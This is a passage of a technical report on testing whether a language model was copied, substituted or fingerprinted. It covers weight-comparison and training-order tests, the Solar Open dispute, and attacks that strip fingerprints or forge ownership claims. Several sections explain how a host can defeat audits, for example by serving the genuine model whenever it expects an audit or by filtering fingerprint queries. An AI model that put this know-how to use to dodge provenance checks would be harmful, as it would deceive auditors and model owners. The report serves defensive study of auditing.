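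Camera examiners have the same problem. The PCE threshold of 60 stopped working for many phones when manufacturers changed their software. An API auditor can add new configurations to the pool as providers adopt them, but the threshold is the largest value any configuration requires, so adding one can raise it but never lower it. As the pool grows, the test flags fewer honest providers but also misses more substitutes.

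LINEUP avoids stored calibration by collecting its references during the audit. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days after the reseller's replies, and the test flagged 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. He attributes these false flags to the delay and advises auditors to collect references within the same minute as the replies. The evidence is weak, because a test that wrongly flags 5% of honest sessions on average would flag three or more of 24 about 12% of the time, and that run also used a different reasoning setting. Collecting references promptly is still sensible, because Leshin and colleagues' results show that an endpoint can change within days.

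Even with fresh references, the guarantee holds only if the reseller and the auditor use the same configuration. A reseller that forwards requests to the official API can meet this condition, but a company that hosts open weights on its own machines may not. When configurations differ, the false-alarm rate depends on the score used. With a classifier's score, changes in temperature, truncation, system prompt or precision led to false alarms in 0% to 14% of sessions, compared with 5% to 7% when nothing changed. With a score based on the model's own token probabilities, a change of temperature led to a false alarm every time.

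The pooled test suits audits of open models that many companies host in their own ways, because it allows for differences that LINEUP's guarantee doesn't cover. It can't audit a reseller of Claude or GPT, because the auditor doesn't have the weights. LINEUP can, for about $0.45 for four turns with Sonnet, but it uses the official API as its reference. If the developer quietly replaced the model there, the reference outputs would change too, and the test wouldn't detect the replacement.

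Both methods still have far higher false-alarm rates than camera examiners accept. In tests on local models, lowering LINEUP's rate from 5% to 1% while keeping detection high required eight references per turn instead of four. A camera examiner could likewise rank a suspect's phone among others of the same model and software version. If an innocent phone is equally likely to take any rank, it comes first among 100 phones 1% of the time, so a false-alarm rate of one in 42,000 would require about 42,000 phones. An API auditor, by contrast, can get another reference answer from Sonnet for about three cents.

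## Testing whether a model was copied from another's weights

A developer may suspect that a competitor took its model's weights, changed them and released the result under a new name. The null hypothesis is that the two companies trained their models independently, each from its own random starting weights. As with cameras, the test flags a match, so a false alarm harms a company that trained its own model.

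False alarms are a serious risk because independently trained models can be very similar. Developers borrow designs that already work. Upstage, a Korean company, deliberately kept the design of its Solar Open model close to those of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese model GLM-4.5 (*Solar Open Technical Report*, 2026). Developers also train on much of the same public text, and on text that other models wrote. Solar Open's 20 trillion training tokens included 4.5 trillion synthetic ones. If two companies use the same model to write training text, their own models may both learn the patterns in its output.

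### Copying weights and imitating outputs

A developer can also imitate a model without having its weights. In distillation, the developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may then answer much like the teacher, even if its weights have a different origin.

A model's weights and some of its training data can come from different developers. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by taking the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B and training them further on answers from its own R1 model. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) compares models by a set of numbers calculated from their attention weights and counts any distance below 24 as a match. The distilled model was only 3.4 from the Qwen model. A test of its answers might well point to R1 instead, and both results would be correct.

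A match can't show whether the company had permission to use the weights, because a licensed host and a thief can run identical copies. Meta's Llama 3 licence, for example, lets other companies build products on the model if they acknowledge it. An investigator would therefore also have to check the licence and any contracts.

### The Solar Open dispute

On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the Korean company Sionic AI, claimed on LinkedIn that Upstage had derived Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by China's Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he had found a 96.8% similarity between some LayerNorm weights in the two models. These weights rescale the numbers passing through each layer by multiplying them. They usually start at 1, and most stay positive during training.

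The accusation threatened Upstage's place in a government programme to build Korean models from scratch. KoreaTechDesk reports that the science ministry's criteria for originality included random starting weights and a complete record of training. On 2 January, Upstage presented its training logs and saved checkpoints at a public verification session in Seoul, streamed on YouTube. The model's error started high and fell gradually, as expected with random starting weights. A model built on GLM's weights would normally start with a much lower error.

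Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, also argued that LayerNorm weights would look similar in any two language models. Ko apologized on 3 January and acknowledged making the accusation before doing further internal checks and cross-verification.

KoreaTechDesk reports from the session that only 0.0004% of Solar's parameters matched GLM's. This is probably the share of the model that Ko had compared, so it doesn't show how much of the rest matched. Solar has 48 layers, each with two sets of 4,096 LayerNorm weights, and these 393,216 weights are 0.0004% of its 102.6 billion parameters.

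### Why unrelated weights looked 96% alike

Ko used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

If most of the numbers are positive, the result is high even when the lists have nothing to do with each other. For two long lists of independent numbers with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is about

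$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the cosine is $1/1.04$, or about 0.96. It is 0.968 when the standard deviation is about 18% of the mean.

The problem appears even in lists of four numbers. Let $a$ be (1.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8) and $b$ be (1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.8). Knowing whether a number in $a$ is high or low doesn't help to predict the number in the same position in $b$. The products of numbers in the same position add up to 4.00, and the squares in each list add up to 4.16, so the cosine is $4.00/4.16$, or 0.96. Subtracting the mean of 1 from each list leaves (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2). The products now add up to zero, so the cosine is zero.

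Camera examiners subtract row and column averages from a fingerprint for much the same reason. After the subtraction, the cosine between two unrelated lists of 4,096 numbers has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016, so it should be within a few hundredths of zero.

Ko's company, Sionic AI, later repeated the comparison with the means removed in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. The analysis also includes two models whose origins were not in dispute: INTELLECT-3, an openly declared fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently.

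| Models compared | Relationship | Cosine | Cosine after subtracting means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | Derived | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Phi had a higher ordinary cosine similarity with GLM than Solar did. If Ko had compared GLM with even one unrelated model before posting, he would have seen that his figure was unremarkable. This is the same precaution as scoring a photograph against other phones to find the background score. Sionic AI says the original claim was 0.99, not the 96.8% reported in the press, but given Phi's scores, 0.99 is no more convincing.

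Solar's layers were also about as similar to the GLM layers of the same number (average cosine 0.950) as to all the others (0.940). Removing the means reduced these averages to 0.013 and 0.011. In a real copy, we would expect matching layers to stand out after this step.

Fine-tuning had changed more than 90% of the LayerNorm weights in INTELLECT-3's first three layers, though only slightly. The near-perfect match with INTELLECT-3 would mean little if its LayerNorm weights had not changed.

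Sionic AI concludes that LayerNorm weights alone can't show whether one model derives from another. These weights are a tiny part of the model, and someone disguising a copy could rearrange them. The corrected analysis removes the evidence against Upstage. The evidence that the company trained Solar from scratch comes from the training records. Sionic AI recommends two more thorough weight tests, HuRef and REEF, for future comparisons, but Zhang, Xu and Zheng report that REEF often flags independent models too.

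### Shuffling the hidden units

Sionic needed other companies' models to learn what a normal score was. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows how to make the comparison models from one of the two models under test.

Each layer of a language model has thousands of hidden units, each of which computes a number and passes it on. Their order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change the model's outputs. The starting weights are random and standard training methods treat all the units alike, so every order is equally likely. If two models are trained independently, similar units will therefore be in the same positions only by chance, even if the models share a design and training data. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but doesn't reorder them.

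The tester measures how similar the two models' weights are, position by position, then shuffles the units of one model and measures again. If the models are independent, the original order is no more likely than any shuffled one to give a high similarity. After $T$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{T+1}$$

where $b$ is the number of shuffled versions at least as similar to the other model as the original, with ties broken at random. If the original beats all 99 shuffled versions, $p$ is 0.01. The same reasoning gives LINEUP its false-alarm rate, but here the tester makes the references by shuffling.

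A p-value as low as the camera test's false-alarm rate would take about 42,000 shuffles, each followed by a comparison of billions of weights. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues therefore developed a faster version. It pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. It then checks whether the paired units have the same positions, using Spearman's rank correlation:

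$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

Here $h$ is the number of units and $d_i$ is the difference in position between unit $i$ and its partner. Suppose there are five units, and the first three pair with units in the same positions while the last two are swapped. The sum of squared differences is 2, so $r$ is 0.9. Of the 120 possible orders, five give a correlation at least that high, so the p-value is about 0.04. With thousands of units, a real copy gives a much smaller p-value. Fisher's method then combines the p-values from all the layers.

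"Independence Tests for Language Models" reports tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. Its faster test gave p-values below $10^{-307}$ for all 69 related pairs. One of the related models was Llemma, which was built by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

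Comparing outputs worked much worse. CodeLlama is derived from Llama 2, but its next-token probabilities were further from Llama 2's than those of two separately trained models were.

The most demanding check for false alarms used two models with the OLMo design that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. The faster test compared their weights at four stages of training and gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82, which showed no sign of copying.

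The false-alarm rate doesn't depend on how similar the designs, data or outputs are, because none of these determines the order of the hidden units. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues therefore count a distilled student as independent of its teacher if it started from its own random weights. The theory also holds however the suspected company trained its model, as long as the other model's training treated all hidden units alike. A method that gave units different learning rates based on their positions would violate that condition.

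This is a firmer basis than the theory behind the camera threshold, which assumed that chance correlations in real photographs follow a bell curve. Even so, nobody should quote $10^{-307}$ in court as the chance of a mistake, because the conversion from rank correlation to p-value is approximate and the chance that someone mislabelled a file is far higher.

The basic test requires the weights of both models, and the models must have the same architecture. It also fails if someone reorders the units after copying the model. A second version allows for reordering and changes in architecture. It pairs the two models' units twice, using a different set of incoming weights each time, and checks whether the pairings agree. This version correctly linked layers of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B to the larger Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had cut down to make the 3B model.

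No proof guarantees the second version's false-alarm rate. Its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. But those pairs came from only six separately trained families, so they are much weaker evidence than 141 pairs of separately trained models would be.

### Which model came first

A match between two sets of weights doesn't show which one, if either, was copied from the other. The chat models Vicuna 1.5 and Orca 2 both derive from Llama 2, so their weights match, although neither was copied from the other. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues list this as a limitation of their tests.

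A third model from the same family can help show which of two models is the parent. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats each model's weights as a point in space and measures the direction from one model to another. Two developers who fine-tune the same parent usually move its weights in almost unrelated directions, so the directions from the parent to the two derived models are about 90 degrees apart and their cosine is close to zero. The directions from one derived model to the parent and to the other derived model are more similar. If both developers moved the weights equally far, the angle is 45 degrees and the cosine about 0.71. The model with the lower cosine is probably the parent.

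Across 176 language models from 16 families, this method identified the parent in 95.3% of decisions about known parent–child pairs. It requires all three sets of weights, and the tester must already know that the models are related. The true relationships came from descriptions that developers posted with their models, so errors in those descriptions would affect the result.

### Traces of the training order

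An owner who can't get the suspect model's weights may still be able to test its outputs against another random choice from training, the order of the training texts, which developers normally shuffle. A model remembers the texts it saw last slightly better than those it saw first. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to detect derived models. A palimpsest is a parchment on which traces of earlier writing remain under the new.

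The owner takes a sample of the training texts and finds out how probable the suspect model considers each one. Some texts are easy to predict for any model, so the owner divides by the probability from an independent reference model. The test statistic is the rank correlation between the result and the text's position in training:

$$\phi = \rho\!\left(\log\frac{\mu_S(x_i)}{\mu_0(x_i)},\; t_i\right)$$

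Here $\mu_S(x_i)$ and $\mu_0(x_i)$ are the probabilities that the suspect and reference models give to text $x_i$, $t_i$ is the text's position in the owner's training order, and $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation. If the suspect has no connection with the owner's training run, its probabilities can't depend on the order, which the owner chose at random, so the correlation should be close to zero even if both companies trained on the same texts.

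The correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but the test combines many texts. With a million texts, a correlation of 0.01 is as strong evidence as it was for the million-pixel photograph.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia, a family of open research models, and 12 from OLMo. The p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ for all but four of the Pythia-based models and below $10^{-4}$ for every OLMo-based model. All four exceptions were of the smallest size tested. Three of them had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so a copier might escape detection by damaging the model.

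The test produced no apparent false alarms on closely related models. The Pythia developers trained some models on a large text collection called the Pile and others on a version without duplicates, and they shuffled the two versions separately. In ten comparisons between a base model and the data order used for the other version, the lowest p-value was 0.016. Ten tests would produce a p-value that low by chance about 15% of the time.

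An eleventh comparison gave a p-value of about $10^{-60}$. The model's documentation says it was trained on the Pile with duplicates removed, but the model matched the order of the full Pile instead. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that someone probably mislabelled it. Mistakes of this kind make tiny p-values misleading as error rates.

Using a closely related model as the reference even makes the test more sensitive. For one Pythia model and 20 million tokens, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference, 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference, and $8 \times 10^{-20}$ with the Pythia model trained on the other version of the data.

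Many APIs don't return the probability of a chosen text. The owner can instead send the start of each training text and check whether the model's next token matches the original. This test gave a p-value of $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$ for OLMo itself, using three million openings from its training data and one reply to each. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated in May 2025 that a test using eight million short texts would cost about $179 at GPT-4.1 mini's prices.

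Testing is much harder when the owner has only text found online. One method counts short phrases in the text that also appear in the training data and checks whether they come mostly from later batches. The median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens from a Pythia model and 0.002 with 6.4 million. Another method repeats the last part of the owner's model's training several times on reshuffled data, then checks whether the original model assigns the text an unusually high probability compared with the retrained versions. With OLMo 2 7B, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but the results varied widely because there were only two retrained versions.

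This test also separates copying from imitation differently than the hidden-unit test does. Its null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the owner's whole training run, including anything the resulting model wrote. A student model distilled from those outputs isn't independent in this sense, and the experiments with found text suggest that outputs can contain traces of the training order. The main experiments used fine-tuned models, so they don't show how strongly a distilled student would match.

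The main obstacle is that the test requires the training order, which few companies publish. Zhipu could in principle have used its own records to run the test on Solar, but Ko could not. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that an owner who wants outside verification could disclose part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

### Thresholds from unrelated models

A tester without the weights or the training order can still compare the models' answers, but must use other models to measure how much agreement is normal. Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena proposed such a test in 2025. It sends many prompts to the suspect model and its supposed parent, and counts how often they produce the same token. It also counts how often unrelated control models match the parent, and flags the suspect if it matches the parent significantly more often than they do.

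Li and colleagues ran this test on 160 derived models and detected 146 of them (91.25%). They also made 2,400 comparisons between derived models and base models from other families. The reported precision of 99.32% implies one false alarm in those comparisons, a rate of about 0.04%.

That low rate applies to models from different families. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the same kind of test on two Pythia models trained separately, one on each version of the Pile.

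| Compared with Pythia 1.4B | Relationship | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ten control models | Unrelated | 0.49 to 0.65 |
| Pythia 1.4B trained without duplicates | Trained separately on similar data | 0.798 |
| Fine-tune on technical documentation | Derived | 0.771 |
| Fine-tune for chat | Derived | 0.821 |

Compared with the controls, the separately trained model had a p-value of about $10^{-5}$, so the test would have flagged it as a copy. A higher threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the first derived model scored lower than the separately trained one. The experiment may exaggerate how often this happens, since the prompts came from the Pile and both models had probably seen them in training. But it shows that ten unrelated controls can give a very misleading idea of how similar two independent models can be.

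*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tried to make the answers more distinctive. Its method, LLMPrint, starts with the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and adds a sequence of tokens. An optimization program chooses the sequence so that the original model is almost equally likely to output either of two particular words, with one slightly more likely. About 300 such prompts give a list of the more likely word in each pair. A model derived from the original should match most of this list, while an unrelated model should match only some of it.

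The tester sets the threshold at the average agreement of unrelated models plus a chosen number of standard deviations. If the API returns probabilities, one query per prompt shows which word the suspect model is most likely to output. If it returns only text, the tester sends each prompt about 100 times, or 30,000 queries in all.

Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on five base models and about 700 variants that others had fine-tuned or quantized. Depending on the base model, it detected 87.5% to 96.7% of variants using output probabilities and 81.2% to 98.4% using text alone. The highest false-alarm rate for any base model and type of variant was 0.6% with probabilities and 1.5% with text. LLMmap's false-alarm rates on variants of Llama 3 8B were much higher, at 8.2% for fine-tuned models and 56.3% for quantized ones.

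The researchers attribute the missed detections to damage from fine-tuning or quantization. The missed variants of Mistral 7B had lost about 20 percentage points on the benchmark where they did worst. But for the DeepSeek base model the average loss was only about five points, so the test also missed some copies that still worked reasonably well.

LLMPrint's false-alarm rates also leave out the hardest comparisons. The tests used five base models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B, SmolLM2 135M and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B), and the unrelated models for each were all variants of the other four. The closest relatives were probably the Qwen3 and distilled DeepSeek models, because Alibaba developed both Qwen3 and the earlier Qwen weights that the DeepSeek model was built from. The tests did not include two separately trained models with the same design and nearly the same data, like the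 Pythia pair. When LLMPrint tested for Llama 3 8B, it flagged none of the 373 unrelated fine-tuned models, but these came from only four base models, so the result is weaker evidence than it would be for 373 separately trained models.

Zhang, Xu and Zheng also set the threshold for their weight-based test empirically, choosing 24 after comparing two target models with known relatives and ten unrelated models. The nearest unrelated model was at a distance of 34.5, while one heavily pruned copy of Llama 2 was at 23.3, just inside the threshold. The comparison did not include an earlier model from either target's series, which would have been a harder test. Ten models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

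As in the 2009 camera study, the hard comparisons are between sources of the same design. A camera examiner can buy more phones of the suspect's model as controls. For a language model, the equivalent control is a second training run with the same design and data but different random starting weights, which would be very expensive for a large commercial model. The Pythia and OLMo comparisons were possible only because researchers had trained such models themselves and, in Pythia's case, released them.

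## Forged fingerprints, removed fingerprints and false accusations

The false-alarm rates given so far mostly come from sources that nobody had tampered with. In the Flickr test, a false match happened when two cameras' patterns agreed by accident. Someone with a working method for planting one camera's fingerprint in another camera's picture would produce a false match nearly every time, whether the rate of accidental matches is one in 42,000 or one in a billion.

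Detection rates have the same weakness, because most of the derived models in the previous section came from developers who had no reason to hide the models' origin, whereas a thief would try to. A dishonest accuser can also create a false match without altering the suspect's model, by choosing the questions used to test it.

### Framing a camera's owner

A camera's fingerprint isn't secret if the camera's owner posts photographs online. Anyone can estimate it from a few dozen of them, as an examiner would, and add a faint copy to a picture from another camera. Goljan, Fridrich and Chen, in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, studied forgeries of this kind that looked identical to the original pictures but could pass the standard test.

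A forger may leave other clues, such as compression settings that the victim's camera never uses. A careful forger can avoid many of these by starting with a picture from the same camera model. Goljan and colleagues therefore looked for a trace that is harder to avoid.

A forger estimates a camera's fingerprint, known as its photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), by averaging the noise in stolen photographs. Averaging reduces the random noise in those photographs but doesn't remove all of it, and the forger copies the remainder into the forged picture along with the PRNU. The forged picture therefore has more noise in common with each stolen photograph than two genuine pictures from one camera would have, which can expose the forgery.

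In the earlier example, PRNU contributed about 0.7 brightness levels and other noise about 3. Correlation depends on the squares of these numbers, so the other noise counts about 18 times as much, and averaging $N$ photographs divides its contribution by $N$. The forged picture's correlation with each photograph the forger used should therefore be about 92% higher than normal if the forger used 20 photographs, and about 18% higher with 100.

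### The triangle test

To use this trace, the camera's owner has to know what correlation would be normal. She first makes a clean fingerprint, $\hat K_A$, from pictures that the forger can't have used. Let $I$ be one of her old photographs, $J$ the questioned picture, and $W_I$ and $W_J$ their noise residuals. If the two pictures have only PRNU in common, the correlation between their residuals should be about

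$$\hat c = \mathrm{corr}(W_I, I\hat K_A)\;\mathrm{corr}(W_J, J\hat K_A)\;\frac{\mu}{q^2}$$

The two correlations measure how strongly her camera's fingerprint shows in each picture. The factor $\mu$ adjusts for whether it is strong in the same areas of both, and $q$ is the quality of her clean fingerprint, which would be 1 if it were perfect. The test quantity is the difference between the actual correlation and the predicted one:

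$$D = \mathrm{corr}(W_I, W_J) - \lambda\hat c$$

The constant $\lambda$ corrects the prediction for the questioned picture. The owner estimates $\lambda$ from photographs that the forger can't have used. She also uses these photographs to measure how much $D$ varies by chance, then sets a threshold for $D$ that gives a false-alarm rate she will accept.

Suppose the two correlations with her fingerprint are 0.12 and 0.10, $\mu$ is 1, $q$ is 0.8 and $\lambda$ is 1.1. The predicted correlation is $1.1 \times 0.012/0.64$, or about 0.021. If the actual correlation is 0.035, $D$ is 0.014, which suggests that the forger used this photograph.

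The test requires the questioned picture, some of the stolen photographs and either the camera or new pictures from it. For the clean fingerprint, 15 evenly lit pictures worked as well as 100. The owner may have none of the stolen photographs, for instance if the forger borrowed the camera, took pictures and erased them. She can then compare two forged pictures with each other, because both contain the same leftover noise.

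Goljan and colleagues planted the fingerprint of a Canon G2 in six pictures from another Canon model. They calibrated the test with 669 photographs from the G2 that had not been used to make the forgeries. The ranges below cover the six pictures.

| Photographs used for the forgery | Stolen photographs detected, 0.1% false alarms | Stolen photographs detected, 0.01% false alarms | Second forgery detected, 0.1% false alarms | Second forgery detected, 0.01% false alarms |
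|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 95–100% | 82–99% | 73–95% |
| 50 | 60–100% | 40–98% | 63–95% | 52–92% |
| 100 | 20–76% | 6–61% | 40–85% | 28–79% |

Even a low detection rate can clear the owner, because she doesn't have to find every stolen photograph. Suppose she has posted 700 photographs and the forger used 100 of them. With a detection rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the test would flag about 20 of the stolen photographs and, on average, fewer than one of the others. She can also combine the results for many photographs. For one forgery made from 100 photographs, the test detected 48% of them when it checked them one at a time. When the researchers pooled the results for 40 photographs, about half of them stolen, they detected the forgery 99% of the time.

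If the forger used more than about 200 photographs, testing them one by one would probably be unreliable. The 0.01% false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it comes from a curve fitted to the 669 innocent photographs, and these are too few to confirm such a low rate.

The experiment used one victim's camera, an old model. Two genuine portraits from a recent iPhone share Apple's artificial noise as well as PRNU. Unless the examiner removes that noise first, the test could flag an authentic picture as a forgery and help a guilty owner.

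### Hiding a copied model

A company that runs a stolen model wants to remove a fingerprint rather than plant one. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten methods for recognizing a copied language model through its API. Most of these methods use secret questions that the copied model should answer in a particular way. Some owners train these answers into the model before releasing it, while others search for questions that it already answers unusually.

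The researchers assumed that the company hosting the copy has its weights and knows how the method works, but doesn't know the secret questions. They also assumed that the company has no equally good model of its own, since a company that had one would have little reason to steal another.

The best attacks blocked recognition on every secret question for eight of the ten methods, and on 94% and 65% of the questions for the other two. The models usually kept at least 90% of their original performance on four benchmarks. More forgiving answer checks reduced the attacks' success to about 90% and 95% for two of the eight methods.

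The methods failed for several reasons. Many accept only an exact answer, so a small change in wording can defeat them. Models tend to assign unusually high probability to answers that their owners trained into them, so those answers are easier to spot. Questions found by automated search often look like gibberish, and a host can refuse to answer them. One method adds a statistical watermark to answers on certain subjects, but the watermark also appears in other answers, where the host can learn to recognize it.

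Nasery and colleagues recommend fingerprints whose questions look like those of ordinary users and whose answers don't stand out in the model's probabilities. They also advise owners to avoid checks that depend on exact recall, and to make the fingerprints independent so that finding one doesn't reveal the others.

LLMPrint was not among the ten methods, but its prompts also contain token sequences found by automated search, so a host might be able to filter them out.

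The attacks don't apply to tests that compare weights directly, and the study covered only chat models with up to about eight billion parameters. Nasery and colleagues say the rank test, which uses ordinary questions, doesn't have these weaknesses. But a provider can defeat even a good test by serving the genuine model whenever it expects an audit, much like the reseller that switches models after the first few turns of a conversation.

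*From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes SimPrint, a method that tolerates some wrong answers. The owner spreads a 64-bit signature over 192 ordinary questions, each with two plausible answers, and edits the model to change its answers to about half of them. The answers form 24 groups of eight, and an error-correcting code can recover the signature even if up to eight groups contain errors. SimPrint recovered the signature from all three models tested, including after fine-tuning, merging, pruning and quantization. These are common modifications, though, and a host that designed an attack specifically against SimPrint might have more success removing the signature.

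### False ownership claims

In a method like SimPrint, a secret key determines which answer to each question counts as 0 and which as 1. An accuser who chooses the key after seeing a model's answers could make any model match their signature. Suppose the signature is 1, 0, 1 and an unrelated model answers three questions with "Paris", "tennis" and "Oslo". The accuser can then choose a key in which "Paris" means 1, "tennis" means 0 and "Oslo" means 1.

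If the accuser must fix the meanings beforehand, a model whose answers are random with respect to the key has a one-in-eight chance of matching all three. For SimPrint's 192 questions, Hong and colleagues calculate that the chance is about $2 \times 10^{-33}$, even allowing for error correction.

An owner can fix the key without revealing it by using a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any data into a short code. In practice, nobody can recover the data from the code or find different data with the same code. Before releasing the model, the owner computes

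$$c = H(w \,\|\, \kappa \,\|\, s)$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $w$ the signature, $\kappa$ the key, $s$ a random number, and $\|$ means that the items are joined together. The owner then sends $c$ to a trusted timestamping service. In a dispute, the owner reveals $w$, $\kappa$ and $s$. The judge recomputes $c$ and checks that its timestamp is earlier than the disputed model's release.

A commitment stops the accuser from adapting the test to the suspect model, but a dishonest accuser could still commit in advance to answers that nearly every model gives. The calculation of $2 \times 10^{-33}$ would not apply to such a test, because it assumes that unrelated models' answers are random with respect to the key.

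In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had already demonstrated this kind of cheating with image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. In the methods they studied, an accuser typically submits pictures with the unusual labels its own model gives them, and the judge checks whether the suspect model gives the same labels. Liu and colleagues slightly altered 100 pictures so that many independently trained models would make the same mistakes. They didn't need access to the suspect model, so an accuser could commit to such pictures before that model existed.

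The researchers tested false claims against six methods for proving model ownership, in seven setups. All 42 claims passed a medium threshold, and 35 passed the strictest one. One setup targeted Rekognition, Amazon's commercial face-analysis service. For five of the methods, Rekognition gave the expected labels for about 68% of the pictures, which exceeded even the strictest thresholds of 2% to 59%. Some agreement was inevitable because only two labels were possible. Preparing the pictures took less than 20 minutes on one GPU, excluding time to train the helper models.

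The judge can guard against this by running the accuser's test on models known to be independent and rejecting the claim if the test flags them too. Comparing a photograph with other phones of the same model works for the same reason. An accuser who can query the judge's models many times might still design a test that does not flag them, so Liu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of claims or making them expensive.

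The judge could also choose the test inputs, which prevents the accuser from preparing them. For methods that fingerprint a finished model, the judge can choose them after a dispute arises, provided the accuser committed to the model itself beforehand.

Later proposals also try to prevent false claims. *FIT-Print* (2025) demonstrates such claims against three fingerprinting methods and proposes fingerprints aimed at a specific target as a remedy. *iSeal* (2025) uses a registration authority and a judge, and keeps part of the secret outside the model, where a thief who has the weights can't find it. But in tests by Hong and colleagues, iSeal's success rate was only 10% on an unmodified Llama 3 8B model carrying its fingerprint, compared with 100% on Qwen3 8B.

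Other tests in this report need similar precautions. In the test based on training order, an owner could invent an order that fits the suspect model's probabilities, so the owner must prove that the order existed earlier. An API auditor could try several sets of prompts and report only the most damaging result. If each of 20 independent sets has a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest provider has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The auditor should therefore fix the prompts, the number of queries and the threshold before starting.

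*DistDNA* (2026), which identifies language models from their answers, warns that false attributions can cause legal and reputational harm. It recommends that no one act on a match without supporting documents or a comparison of the models' weights, and that the accused have a way to contest the match.

### A signature that is expensive to forge

A camera's fingerprint is easy to forge because a few dozen pictures reveal most of it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a pattern in language models that takes far more outputs to copy. The pattern comes from the last two steps in calculating the token probabilities.

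Before those steps, the model has a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is called the hidden size. The model rescales the list to a fixed length, which places it on the surface of a sphere in $d$ dimensions. It then stretches, rotates and shifts the sphere to produce one score for every token:

$$\ell = W(\gamma \odot \hat x + \beta), \qquad \|\hat x\| = 1$$

Here $\hat x$ is the rescaled list, $\odot$ means number-by-number multiplication, and $W$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights. Stretching a sphere gives an ellipsoid, which Finlayson and colleagues call an ellipse. Every set of scores must lie on the ellipsoid's surface, whatever the prompt. A checker can recover the scores from the log-probabilities, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the result.

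Checking an output takes little compute because it only requires reversing these steps and measuring the length of the result. Suppose $d$ is 2 and the weights stretch a circle to three times its width. An output of (1.8, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0.8), whose length is exactly 1, so it passes. An output of (2.0, 0.8) becomes (0.67, 0.8), whose length is about 1.04, so it fails. In tests with open models, outputs were always closest to their own model's ellipse, by several orders of magnitude. The check also distinguished a model from a version saved slightly earlier in the same training run.

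Forging a new output without the weights is much harder, because the forger first has to find the ellipse. Its equation has $d(d+3)/2$ unknown coefficients, and the forger needs about one output for each, which means five outputs when $d$ is 2 but about 8.4 million when $d$ is 4,096. If the API reveals only a few log-probabilities at a time, each output requires about $d$ queries. Each output also needs a different prompt, and prompt length grows with $\log d$. Since the number of outputs grows as $d^2$, the total amount of prompt text the forger has to send grows as $d^3\log d$.

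The forger then has to solve about $d^2/2$ equations with as many unknowns. Standard methods take time proportional to the cube of that number, or $d^6$, so doubling the hidden size $d$ multiplies the work by 64. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that collecting the outputs would cost over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters, at September 2025 prices. Extrapolating from much smaller cases, they estimate that solving the equations for the larger model would take about 16,000 years on 64 processors. They caution that this is only a rough guide, and a faster algorithm may exist.

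The check needs far more access than most APIs provide. Finlayson and colleagues assume access to log-probabilities for at least $d$ tokens at every step, but none of the eleven providers in the March 2025 survey returned more than 20. In October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider whose API could supply enough, and it could do so only for a few models and through a workaround.

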